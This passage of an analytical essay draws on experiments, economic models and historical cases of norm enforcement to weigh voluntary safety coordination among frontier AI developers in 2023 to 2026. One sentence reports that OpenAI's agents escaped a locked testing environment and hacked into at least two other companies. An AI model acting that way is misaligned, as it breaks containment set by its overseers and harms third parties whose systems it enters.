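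The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. In a later version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped enforce contracts informally. But they maintain that traders also used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents abroad. The two sides still disagree about whether the group was closed, whether it punished cheats collectively, and how much the courts mattered.

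As with the diamond dealers, counting lawsuits can't fully settle the last point. We can be fairly confident that some Maghribi traders relied on people they knew and trusted, but much less confident that the whole community acted together against cheats. Either way, the penalty was losing business with other merchants. AI developers sell mainly to customers, not to one another, so a developer that broke an agreement would have much less to fear from rivals refusing to deal with it.

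## Laboratory experiments on norm enforcement

An experimenter can change one condition, such as access to courts or news of one another's conduct, keep everything else the same and count how many people cooperate. The Geniza letters cannot show how the Maghribi traders would have behaved if either had been missing. Experiments are artificial, though, since the players are usually students who deal with each other through computers and earn about $30.

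### Paying to punish

The second-order problem, of getting anyone to punish cheats, would be less serious if people were willing to do it at their own expense. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether they are. They put 112 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to all four members, so a student who put in *g* tokens earned

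20 − *g* + 0.4*G*,

where *G* is the group's total contribution. If all four gave everything, each earned 32, and if nobody gave anything, each earned 20. But a student who gave nothing while the others gave everything earned 44 and left them with 24 each. Whatever the others did, each token a student gave cost that student 0.6 on balance. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for four people who can also cooperate by halves.

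Each student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied between sessions. In the punishment rounds, students saw what each member had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each penalty point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. A student could spend 9 tokens on five points to destroy 22 of a free rider's 44 tokens, but would receive none of them.

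People who cared only about their own earnings would never punish anyone. The computer shuffled the list of contributions every round, so nobody could build a reputation or track a particular offender. In the last round, punishing could bring no future benefit, so selfish players would not punish and would have no reason to contribute. Since they could all foresee this, they would have no reason to do either in the round before, and so on back to the first.

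The students behaved very differently. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The further a student's contribution fell below the average of the rest of the group, the more the others punished that student. In groups that stayed together, 89 per cent of the students punished for keeping some of their tokens gave more in the next round. By the last round, 82.5 per cent of students in these groups gave all 20 tokens. Students who changed groups never settled on a common standard, and the most common contribution in their last round, 15 tokens, came from only 14 per cent of them. Many people will therefore punish even strangers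 they are unlikely to meet again, but this willingness seems to produce a clear rule only in a stable group.

Punishment also reduced the total earnings of stable groups for the first three rounds, then raised them. In changing groups, it raised total earnings only in the last two rounds.

Contributions held up in the last round because players could still punish each other after seeing what everyone had given. Rivals could not do this to a developer that had moved out of their reach.

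Without punishment, cooperation can fade even among people who want to cooperate. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but prefer to give slightly less than the others. If AI developers responded to each other's caution this way, standards could slip year after year without any company openly breaking an agreement.

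### Punishing people who cooperate

Punishment does not work this well everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token a punisher spent took three from the target. The average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens without punishment to 18.0 with it in Boston, and from 4.9 to 14.1 in Melbourne. But in Muscat the averages were 10.0 without punishment and 9.9 with it, and in Athens they were 6.4 and 5.7. Punishment increased cooperation in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five.

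The main reason was that some students paid to punish people who had given as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It occurred in every city, but was harshest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh and mildest in Boston. Cities with more of it had lower contributions, with a very strong rank correlation (−0.90). Revenge is a likely motive, because students punished cooperators more after being punished themselves. They did not know who had punished them, but a low contributor could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Similarly, an AI company criticised for cutting corners might retaliate against its most careful rival because it seemed most likely to have made the accusation.

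Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions and effective law probably support each other. They contrast this with work that treats informal sanctions as a substitute for law, and they cite Ellickson's book as an example. Their conclusion gives Ellickson's critics more reason to suspect that the law did more for order in Shasta County than the small number of lawsuits suggests.

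But countries differ in many ways besides their courts, and a correlation across 16 groups of students can't isolate the effect of law. The players were also strangers, and Herrmann and colleagues point out that people from societies where most dealings take place within close-knit networks may have seen the other players as outsiders. If so, the game measured how they treat outsiders, and they might punish far more sensibly among people they know.

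### Strangers with no fixed last round

Both of those experiments had a known last round, which companies seldom have. In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) had 160 students at Purdue University play a game with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.95. They divided the students into groups of four, and in every round a computer paired the members at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 25 points each and two defectors got 10 each. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5.

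In the basic version, students saw only their current partner's move and did not know who the partner was. They could therefore deter cheating only through the kind of contagion that Kandori described. With these payoffs, that threat can sustain full cooperation at any discount factor above about 0.44. The other versions gave students more information or let them pay 5 points to take 10 from a partner:

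| What students could see and do | Rate of cooperation | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| See current partner's move | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| See everyone's moves, without identities | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| See current partner's move and pay to punish | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| See everyone's moves, with identities | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Full cooperation was a possible equilibrium in all four versions, so the theory does not explain why cooperation differed between them. Anonymous strangers cooperated more than Camera and Casari had expected. Each student played five games with different people, and cooperation in the basic version rose from 55 per cent in the first two games to 67 per cent in the last two. But in extra sessions with groups of fourteen, which played only one game, it was 23.6 per cent.

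Knowing that someone had cheated did not help unless students also knew who it was. This supports Kandori's idea that labels can sustain cooperation in a community. It also suggests that a yearly count of broken safety promises would do little to restrain AI developers unless it listed the companies responsible.

But students tended to use the names only to stop cooperating with people who had cheated them, and largely ignored what those people had done to others. This is second-party enforcement, well short of the collective boycott that Greif attributes to the Maghribi traders. In a group of four, each student had a one-in-three chance of meeting the same cheat in the next round, so perhaps the victim's own response was enough to deter cheating. Larger groups would need more help from third parties.

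Students who could pay to punish did so in 58 per cent of the cases where they had cooperated and their partner had defected. Of those who paid, 75.5 per cent cooperated in the next round, compared with 46.7 per cent of those who didn't. The effect on the defectors was less clear. Camera and Casari infer that the penalty helped mainly by giving victims an alternative to withdrawing their cooperation from everyone. The comparison does not prove this, because more forgiving students may have been more likely to punish. Still, it suggests that AI developers would benefit from a specific penalty for a breach, so that they could respond without abandoning the whole agreement. Such penalties use up resources, which is why the students who could punish achieved a smaller share of the possible gains than those who could see everyone's record.

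How much the future matters also affects cooperation in the laboratory. Camera and Casari report that the economist Pedro Dal Bó found less cooperation in games with a fixed end than in open-ended games of the same expected length. He also found that people cooperated less when they had less reason to value later rounds. Both results are in the direction the theory of repeated play predicts. But at Purdue, students in the basic version still defected about 40 per cent of the time, even though the discount factor was more than twice as high as it needed to be for cooperation to be sustainable in theory.

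### Small stakes and a reliable experimenter

The Purdue students had little to gain by cheating. Cheating a cooperator raised a student's payoff for the round from 25 to 30, and students earned an average of $29.50 for a two-and-a-half-hour session. Such results cannot show how much a company with billions of dollars at risk would give up to keep an agreement, or to punish a rival that broke one.

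Students are also poor stand-ins for companies. A student annoyed at a free rider can spend a few tokens on punishment without asking anyone. A chief executive who gave up revenue to punish a rival would have to explain it to the board and investors, who might not share the annoyance. But a company can hire investigators, negotiate and plan for years, none of which the students could do. The laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how well companies would enforce norms.

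The fixed rules matter at least as much as the size of the stakes. In all three experiments, the software reported moves accurately and applied every penalty. Nobody could leave the group, hide a move or become too powerful to punish, and the experimenter paid everyone as promised. The laboratory therefore has a sovereign of sorts, though it leaves punishment to the players. These experiments test whether people will enforce a norm when they have reliable means to do so. AI developers would first have to create most of those means. A player who seized the experimenter's money would also model the Foole's stronger case better than one who kept 20 tokens.

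### Whaling on a computer screen

The payoffs in those games already made clear what cooperation meant, so the players did not have to invent a rule. In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012) left players to invent their own. The researchers recruited 144 students to hunt circles on a screen, to test Ellickson's claim that whalers chose their rules to suit their prey.

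A player caught a circle by attaching a line to it, and a whole circle was worth $1. If two players caught the same one, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost. Students hunted in pairs for 13 periods and then in groups of six, and they could chat between hunts. An ordinary line cost 10 cents, and a line that also marked the circle with the player's colour cost 20 cents. The marking line was worth buying only if other players respected the mark after the circle got away.

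Six groups hunted slow circles, which stood in for right whales, and the first line caught one 75 per cent of the time. Six others hunted faster circles, which stood in for sperm whales. The first line caught these only 25 per cent of the time, but made them easier for the next player to catch. Wilson and colleagues expected the first six groups to adopt fast-fish, loose-fish and the other six to adopt iron-holds-the-whale.

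Only three of the twelve groups established an efficient order, and all three hunted the slow circles. In each, somebody proposed a rule in the chat soon after the groups of six formed, and others agreed. One player asked everyone to play nice, with "no pirates". All six groups that hunted the fast circles used more lines consistent with fast-fish, loose-fish than with the rule they were supposed to discover.

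The researchers ran another twelve groups and sorted the players without telling them. Pairs that had seldom struck a circle already on someone else's line went into "Civil" groups, and the rest into "Rude" ones. Over the last six periods with slow circles, the Civil groups averaged 9.3 wasteful strikes and the Rude groups 29.3. In five of the six Civil groups, more than 80 per cent of the other strikes fitted the fast-fish, loose-fish rule. Only one of the six Rude groups became orderly.

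Chapman University's *Research article describing ‘Whalers Rule of Capture’ wins top award* (2012) goes well beyond the results in saying that the students naturally developed the same rules as the whalers. One of the two rules emerged fairly reliably, but only after the researchers had grouped the considerate players together. Wilson and colleagues argue that the whaling industry produced a similar grouping, because captains who could not respect the customs would have gone out of business or found other work. AI companies have no such filter, since they can't choose who enters the industry, and a company that ignores their norms may well attract more customers and investors than one that keeps them.

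The sorted groups later had to switch to the fast circles without warning. On average, wasteful strikes in the Civil groups then began to rise, and three of the six showed a clear break in their behaviour. Ellickson's account would predict more use of marked lines, but the groups did not use them more. This result fits Deal's argument that sperm whales were not the reason for iron-holds-the-whale, but the students had only about half an hour to adapt, while whalers had decades. The students also had a full supply of circles in every period, so they never had to agree on a limit to the catch.

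Some of the Civil groups lost their order when the prey changed, even though they already had a working rule and members inclined to follow it. In the chat, one player wanted to keep to the old rules, and another missed the days when there had been only two of them. Frontier developers would also have to keep revising their rules as new training methods changed what counted as a breach.

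## How enforcement weakens as groups grow and diversify

Norms can become harder to enforce as a group grows and becomes more diverse. In an experiment at Purdue, anonymous students cooperated far less in groups of fourteen than in groups of four. Outside the laboratory, growing groups often become more diverse too, because newcomers bring their own customs and business contacts.

One reason is that news of a breach has further to travel. The economist Avinash Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, gives a formula for the chance that two people have an acquaintance in common, if acquaintances form at random:

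1 − (1 − *p*²)ⁿ⁻²

Here *n* is the number of people and *p* is the chance that any two of them know each other. Suppose everyone knows twenty others. In a community of 101 people, *p* is 0.2, and there is a 98 per cent chance that a cheat's next partner shares an acquaintance with the victim. That chance falls to 33 per cent in a community of 1,001 and to 4 per cent in one of 10,001.

Exclusion also hurts less when a cheat can find other partners. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for cheating, 3 for cooperating and 1 after being found out), cooperation required a discount factor of at least 0.5. If new partners raise what a known cheat earns from 1 to 2.5, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8.

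People with different customs may disagree about what counts as cheating, so one member's punishment may look to another like an unprovoked attack. Each member also has less reason to punish as the group grows. Suppose that shunning a cheat costs a merchant 5 and prevents losses of 100, spread evenly across the group. In a group of ten, the merchant's share of the benefit is 10, so shunning is worthwhile. In a group of a hundred, that share is only 1, so the merchant would rather leave it to somebody else.

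### Dixit's circle of traders

Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, built a model in which honest trade holds up until a community reaches a certain size, after which honest trade shrinks. Traders are spread evenly around a circle, and the distance between them can be geographic, economic or social. Each trades twice, each time with a random partner who is more likely to be near than far. News of cheating is also more likely to reach people near the victim, but trade with distant partners brings larger gains.

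Suppose traders deal with one partner in a first round and a new partner in a second. Someone who cheats in the first round gets a worse deal in the second if the new partner has heard about it. Cheating a neighbour is much riskier than cheating a distant trader, because the news spreads among the people the cheat is most likely to meet next. Traders are therefore honest only with partners within a certain distance.

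In a small enough world, everyone on Dixit's circle is close enough to trade honestly with everyone else. At the critical size, a trader is only just willing to be honest with the person directly opposite. Dixit then adds a few more people on the far side of the circle. A cheat now has more valuable trades to lose, which favours honesty, but some of the people on the far side may no longer hear about the cheating. Dixit calculates that the second effect is usually larger for plausible numbers. When it is, traders start to cheat people they would have treated honestly in the smaller world.

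External enforcement, such as courts, could make everyone honest at a cost. To compare the two, let *L* be the distance to the farthest trader and *X* the distance over which honesty holds. The average gain from honest trade is

[α/(α − θ)] × [1 − e^(−(α − θ)*X*)]/[1 − e^(−α*L*)],

where α measures how quickly meetings become rarer with distance and θ how quickly the gains from trade rise. The table uses α = 1, θ = 0.5 and an enforcement cost of 0.6 per trader. The values of *X* are invented to show the pattern.

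| Distance to farthest trader (*L*) | Distance over which honesty holds (*X*) | Gain without external enforcement | Gain with it, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (everyone) | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.01 | 1.39 |

People are best off in the smallest world, which has no courts. In a world of size 3, many traders cheat, but courts would still cost more than they were worth. At size 4, courts are worth paying for, yet people remain much worse off than in the smallest world. Mid-sized communities do worst because they are too large to govern themselves and too small to get good value from courts. With these numbers, even the largest world does not quite match the smallest, a possibility Dixit jokingly calls an "anti-globalization theorem".

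Peter Leeson's *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* argues that traders can often make themselves more trustworthy to strangers, a possibility the model above leaves out. In Leeson's model, people from different groups send signals that reduce the social distance between them before they trade. He applies it to trade between groups in precolonial Africa. A new AI company could try something similar by letting in outside inspectors before anyone demanded it.

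### Shared forests and crowded prisons

Dixit cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work as part of the evidence that self-governance weakens as groups grow. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water successfully for a long time with others that had failed. She drew eight design principles from the successes. The successful communities had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments also let them organise, and the larger systems were made up of smaller ones. Some of the Spanish irrigation systems she described served thousands of farmers, so the principles did not require a tiny group.

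In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that had tested the principles and found the principles well supported. They suggested splitting three of the principles, for example by separating who may use a resource from where the resource ends. Many of the studies describe particular communities that researchers did not choose at random, so they are better evidence of which features go together than of what causes success.

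The findings on size are less clear. In a 2001 article on village forest councils in the Indian Himalayas, Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal found that medium-sized groups were the most likely to provide guards. Very small groups struggled to pay for a guard, while in large ones the cost of monitoring rose faster than membership. This is almost the opposite of Dixit's result, but his traders rely on gossip and have no guard's wages to share. Amy Poteete and Ostrom later added that a group's size may be a result of its success as well as a cause, which makes simple comparisons between large and small groups hard to interpret.

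In his 2014 book *The Social Order of the Underworld*, the political economist David Skarbek describes how prisoners in California long kept order through an unwritten "convict code" that required them to pay their debts and never inform on one another. A man who broke the code lost his standing, and others could then shun or attack him. Enforcement depended on prisoners knowing one another's reputations, which became harder as the prisons took in more people from more varied backgrounds. The state held about 24,000 prisoners in 1980 and more than 170,000 in 2006.

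Gangs took over the code's role by making each group answer for its members. If a man bought drugs on credit and didn't pay, his gang might cover the debt or punish him itself. The seller only needed to know the buyer's gang, just as the Champagne fair-wardens could put pressure on London without knowing every London merchant. The new order relied on written rules, racial segregation and considerable violence.

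Growth can't be the whole explanation, since the Mexican Mafia, the first of California's major prison gangs, formed in 1957, long before the steepest increase. Skarbek's later comparisons do support his argument. California's women's prisons, which held far fewer people, continued to rely on norms, and English prisons had no gangs with comparable power. Men in English prisons often came from the same area and could find out about each other through people at home. English prisons differ from California's in many other ways too, but the pattern is what one would expect if reputation was keeping order.

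### How diamond dealers lost trust

The diamond trade has also lost much of the order that Bernstein described. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman (2017) reports that trust among merchants had eroded in recent years, and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration as a result. In a 2009 chapter, *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, he had warned that networks based on familiarity fail when they grow so large that members no longer know one another well. A stranger can then pose as a reliable partner who plans to stay in the trade.

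Much of the growth came from India. Antwerp had 25 Jain families in 1937, according to a review of Richman's work by Lee Benham for the Independent Institute, and Jains eventually handled an estimated 80 per cent of the diamonds sold worldwide. By the time of Richman's chapter, cutting factories in Gujarat employed more than 700,000 people. The Jains were also close-knit, so their success at first suggested that a second group could repeat what Jewish dealers had done. Later, according to a summary of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* (2017), Kathiawari families who had worked for the Jains came to control more than half the trade in Surat.

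Each community could discipline its own members, but dealers now had to trust people whom only another community could punish. Richman thought communities had some reason to punish members who cheated outsiders, because a good collective reputation brings everyone more business. But he expected this to take a lot of political resolve and to get harder as each community grew. *Stateless Commerce* also contrasts Jewish dealers' reliance on authority and legal codes with the Jains' preference for consensus and rehabilitation. Jewish dealers could therefore see a Jain effort to reform a cheat as letting him off.

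Disputes between trading centres caused particular trouble. The trade journalist Chaim Even-Zohar (2008) described an arbitration award of about $640,000 against an Israeli dealer, who said nobody had properly told him the hearing date. Both sides took the matter to a New York court. Even-Zohar complained that procedures varied between bourses and that cross-border cases too often caused bad feeling.

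Israel's diamond exchange later brought in a retired judge for its larger disputes. A spokeswoman said in National Jeweler's *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange* that no single case had prompted the change. But the chairman of the Israel Diamond Institute told the trade magazine JCK that he hoped a neutral judge would renew people's confidence. In the same article, a lawyer praised the New York Diamond Dealers Club for "restoring credibility" to its own tribunal, which suggests the tribunal had lost some.

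In 2015 the New York club also began to arbitrate disputes between members and outsiders (Max 2015, *DDC Expands Arbitration Program to Include Transactions with Non-Members*). The club's main penalty is loss of membership, which can't make an outsider pay. In 2025 several traders asked a court to stop an arbitration at the club, and both sides agreed that the only remaining question was whether those traders had been members when the deal took place (New York State Courts 2026). A judge therefore had to decide who was a member, although dealers were supposed to be able to rely on membership to know whom to trust.

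These cases illustrate that enforcement weakened but can't show by how much. The trade around the club had grown, which gave a cheat more places to trade. The club's own size doesn't explain the decline, since its membership had fallen from 2,000 to close to 1,500 by the time its managing director gave an interview for Rapaport News' *New York Adapting to Changing Diamond Market*.

De Beers may also be part of the explanation. Its share of the world's rough diamonds had fallen to about 65 per cent by 2009, so its power to discipline buyers had probably weakened. It also started selling stones under its own brand, bypassing the dealers. Richman describes this as replacing trust with vertical integration, in which one company takes over successive stages of a trade and so no longer has to trust middlemen. Every sale that bypasses the dealers leaves them with less future business to protect.

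### Outsiders who gain from restraint

The group of AI developers that would have to keep an agreement is still small. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) names four companies whose leaders endorsed a slower pace that September: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX. Four companies can keep track of one another fairly easily, but other developers have not agreed to anything.

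Adding members to an agreement makes cheating harder to trace and punish. Outsiders can also make restraint pointless, even if no member cheats. De Beers kept diamond prices stable by controlling supply, but new mines in Canada and Australia sold outside its system and could benefit from those prices without holding back any stones. De Beers had also paid for advertising that promoted everyone's diamonds, and as its market share fell, it began to advertise its own as well.

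AI developers face several kinds of outsider, of which Chinese companies are the closest to the frontier. Companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give people abilities that no later agreement can take back. But most of those people could not afford to train the next frontier model, so they add more to the risk of misuse than to the pressure to race. New laboratories usually start further behind, but a slowdown would help them catch up and attract customers. AI companies cannot keep others out of their industry the way the alpine villagers could keep strangers' cows off their pasture.

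Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing down anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies in democracies to coordinate first and their governments then to seek agreement with authoritarian states. But in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over those states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he says, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

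Suppose the leaders are eight months ahead and halve their speed while the outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders gain half a month every month and catch up after sixteen months. The leaders make eight months' progress in that time, so slowing down delays them by eight months, which they can use for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last thirty-two months, but the total delay would still be eight months. The leaders can choose how to spread the delay, but its total can't exceed their lead.

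The limit applies even if one doesn't care which country wins. Once the outsiders have caught up, they determine when the world first gets a dangerous capability. Further restraint by the former leaders no longer delays that date, though it might still reduce the number of companies taking the risk.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But if Chinese developers are only months behind, the coordination among democracies he proposes can't provide that much time unless the lead grows or the Chinese developers slow down too.

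Outsiders might slow down without agreeing to anything if they rely on the leaders' research. In the example, if the leaders' slowdown cut the outsiders' speed by a quarter, the leaders could run at half speed for thirty-two months before losing their lead, and the delay would double to sixteen months. This advantage disappears if outsiders can advance just as well by themselves or can steal the leaders' work.

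Democracies could also try to extend their lead. Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, says democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Restricting chip exports could preserve that advantage but might also make China less willing to cooperate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that Amodei's adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors behind.

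Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having a similar debate about stopping. This is weak evidence about what Chinese developers would accept if their American rivals offered a verifiable slowdown. He also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, warned that adversaries would catch up but dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. By Amodei's reasoning, they had some room to do so. A lead of several months limits how much they could slow down, but it also means that Chinese competition does not justify refusing to slow down at all.

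A wider agreement could rely on local monitors instead of having every company watch every other. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* models a market in which each small part has a monitor who detects cheating there and tells the other monitors. Governments could monitor their own AI developers in this way, much as each diamond bourse was supposed to discipline its own members. But a bourse has reason to expose a member who cheats foreigners, because the cheating damages the other members' reputations. A government, by contrast, might prefer to keep the advantage if its leading developer had secretly broken the limit.

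## What frontier developers have promised and done

Since 2023, frontier developers have signed joint safety commitments, endorsed slower AI development and held back some of their models. These actions weren't part of an experiment, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies, so the record is better evidence of what the developers did than of why they did it.

When several companies slow down at about the same time, they may be following a norm or just reacting to the same events. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain. Each wants to stay dry, and nobody would reproach a neighbour who preferred to get wet. To tell a norm from a shared reaction, we need to know whether the companies shared a rule, whether breaking it brought any penalty, and whether each company's restraint depended on the others'.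 The last question matters most for the argument with Hobbes, because a company that would hold back whatever its rivals did gives them no reason to hold back in return.

### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and to share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

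The Seoul promise was the closest thing to a shared rule about when to stop, but each company chose its own thresholds. Two companies could therefore keep the promise and stop at very different points. A rival would also struggle to show that a company had crossed a threshold, because the company had set the threshold and could change it.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept the White House commitments, based on what each had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company might protect its weights well and say little about it, so these scores measure visible compliance, which is all that rivals can respond to.

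Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it some weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this. The commitments set no penalty for a breach, and the pressure came from politicians and campaigners, not from the other companies that had signed them.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum brought competitors together, as the cotton associations did, but it had no comparable tribunals or fixed penalties.

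### A pledge withdrawn and a pause begun

Anthropic went further than most in 2023, when it published a policy promising to pause the training of more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned in part that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without similar precautions.

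This resembles Hobbes's warning about whoever performs first, except that here the harm falls on everyone, not just on the one who kept the promise. A company that just didn't want to fall behind might say the same thing, and we can't tell from the decision alone which motive it had.

OpenAI had already made some of its restraint conditional. Its April 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a condition could work as a threat in repeated play, since a careless company would then face less careful rivals. But OpenAI presented it as an adaptation to changed circumstances, not as a punishment, and people outside the industry would bear much of the harm from relaxed requirements.

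Anthropic drew criticism for withdrawing the pledge, but no penalty that visibly stopped it. In November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, citing the February decision among its reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut. These critics were third parties trying to enforce a norm, but they had few ways to penalise the company.

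Anthropic still said it wanted restraint if others would join. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, employees of several developers signed a petition saying that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone.

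Within weeks, OpenAI had slowed down alone. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had hacking abilities at the level OpenAI's own safety framework defines as "critical".

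OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from scores. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August while the company tested safeguards on smaller ones. It also kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 per cent.

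These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI made them under its own rule. It set the threshold, judged whether Astra might have crossed it and decided when to resume. It did not ask its rivals to pause too, or make the length of its pause depend on them. The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down after a serious scare, but it is little evidence of whether developers can hold one another to a rule.

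The delay to Astra was also fairly short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the model was using so much computing power that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

### The endorsements of 12 September

By then Altman had told staff that OpenAI might slow down in coordination with several other laboratories, but that some might not agree. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become standard industry practice until common safety standards existed. Both remarks appear in a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Pachocki was hoping for something close to a norm, which implies that he didn't think one existed yet.

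A day later, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside and had suggested a coordinated plan might come soon.

That same morning, 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz gives a timeline of the replies. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

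The details were most of the problem. Amodei proposed three steps, and each depends on other people to a different degree:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. This requires the whole industry, and Amodei thought some forms of it would need government support to be legal.
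3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic therefore promised on its own to be watched, but its commitment to slow down belonged to the second step and was conditional on others. This is a reasonable way to approach a prisoner's dilemma, because rivals who can check one another's conduct can more easily make and keep a later agreement.

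Amodei did not say how much companies should slow down. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman similarly supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. The four leaders had endorsed pacing without setting a limit that a particular training run could clearly violate.

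The endorsements of Amodei's essay revealed little about what the companies would do. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a listener learns little from a promise to cooperate if the speaker would want the listener to cooperate whether or not the speaker planned to. A developer that planned to slow down would have endorsed the essay because it wanted its rivals to do the same, and a developer that planned to race ahead would have endorsed it because slower rivals would be easier to beat.

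Statements that require a company to give something up are more informative. In the interview where he hinted at a pact, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He also promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators and said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both companies have since let evaluators in, though on different terms.

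Embedded evaluators came closer to becoming a norm than anything else in the essay. The practice was fairly definite, one company publicly adopted it after a rival had, and a company that refused would have had to explain why. But the practice spread by imitation, and nobody had to punish a company for refusing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general strategy of getting other companies to imitate responsible practices a "Race to the Top", and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is also in the lead.

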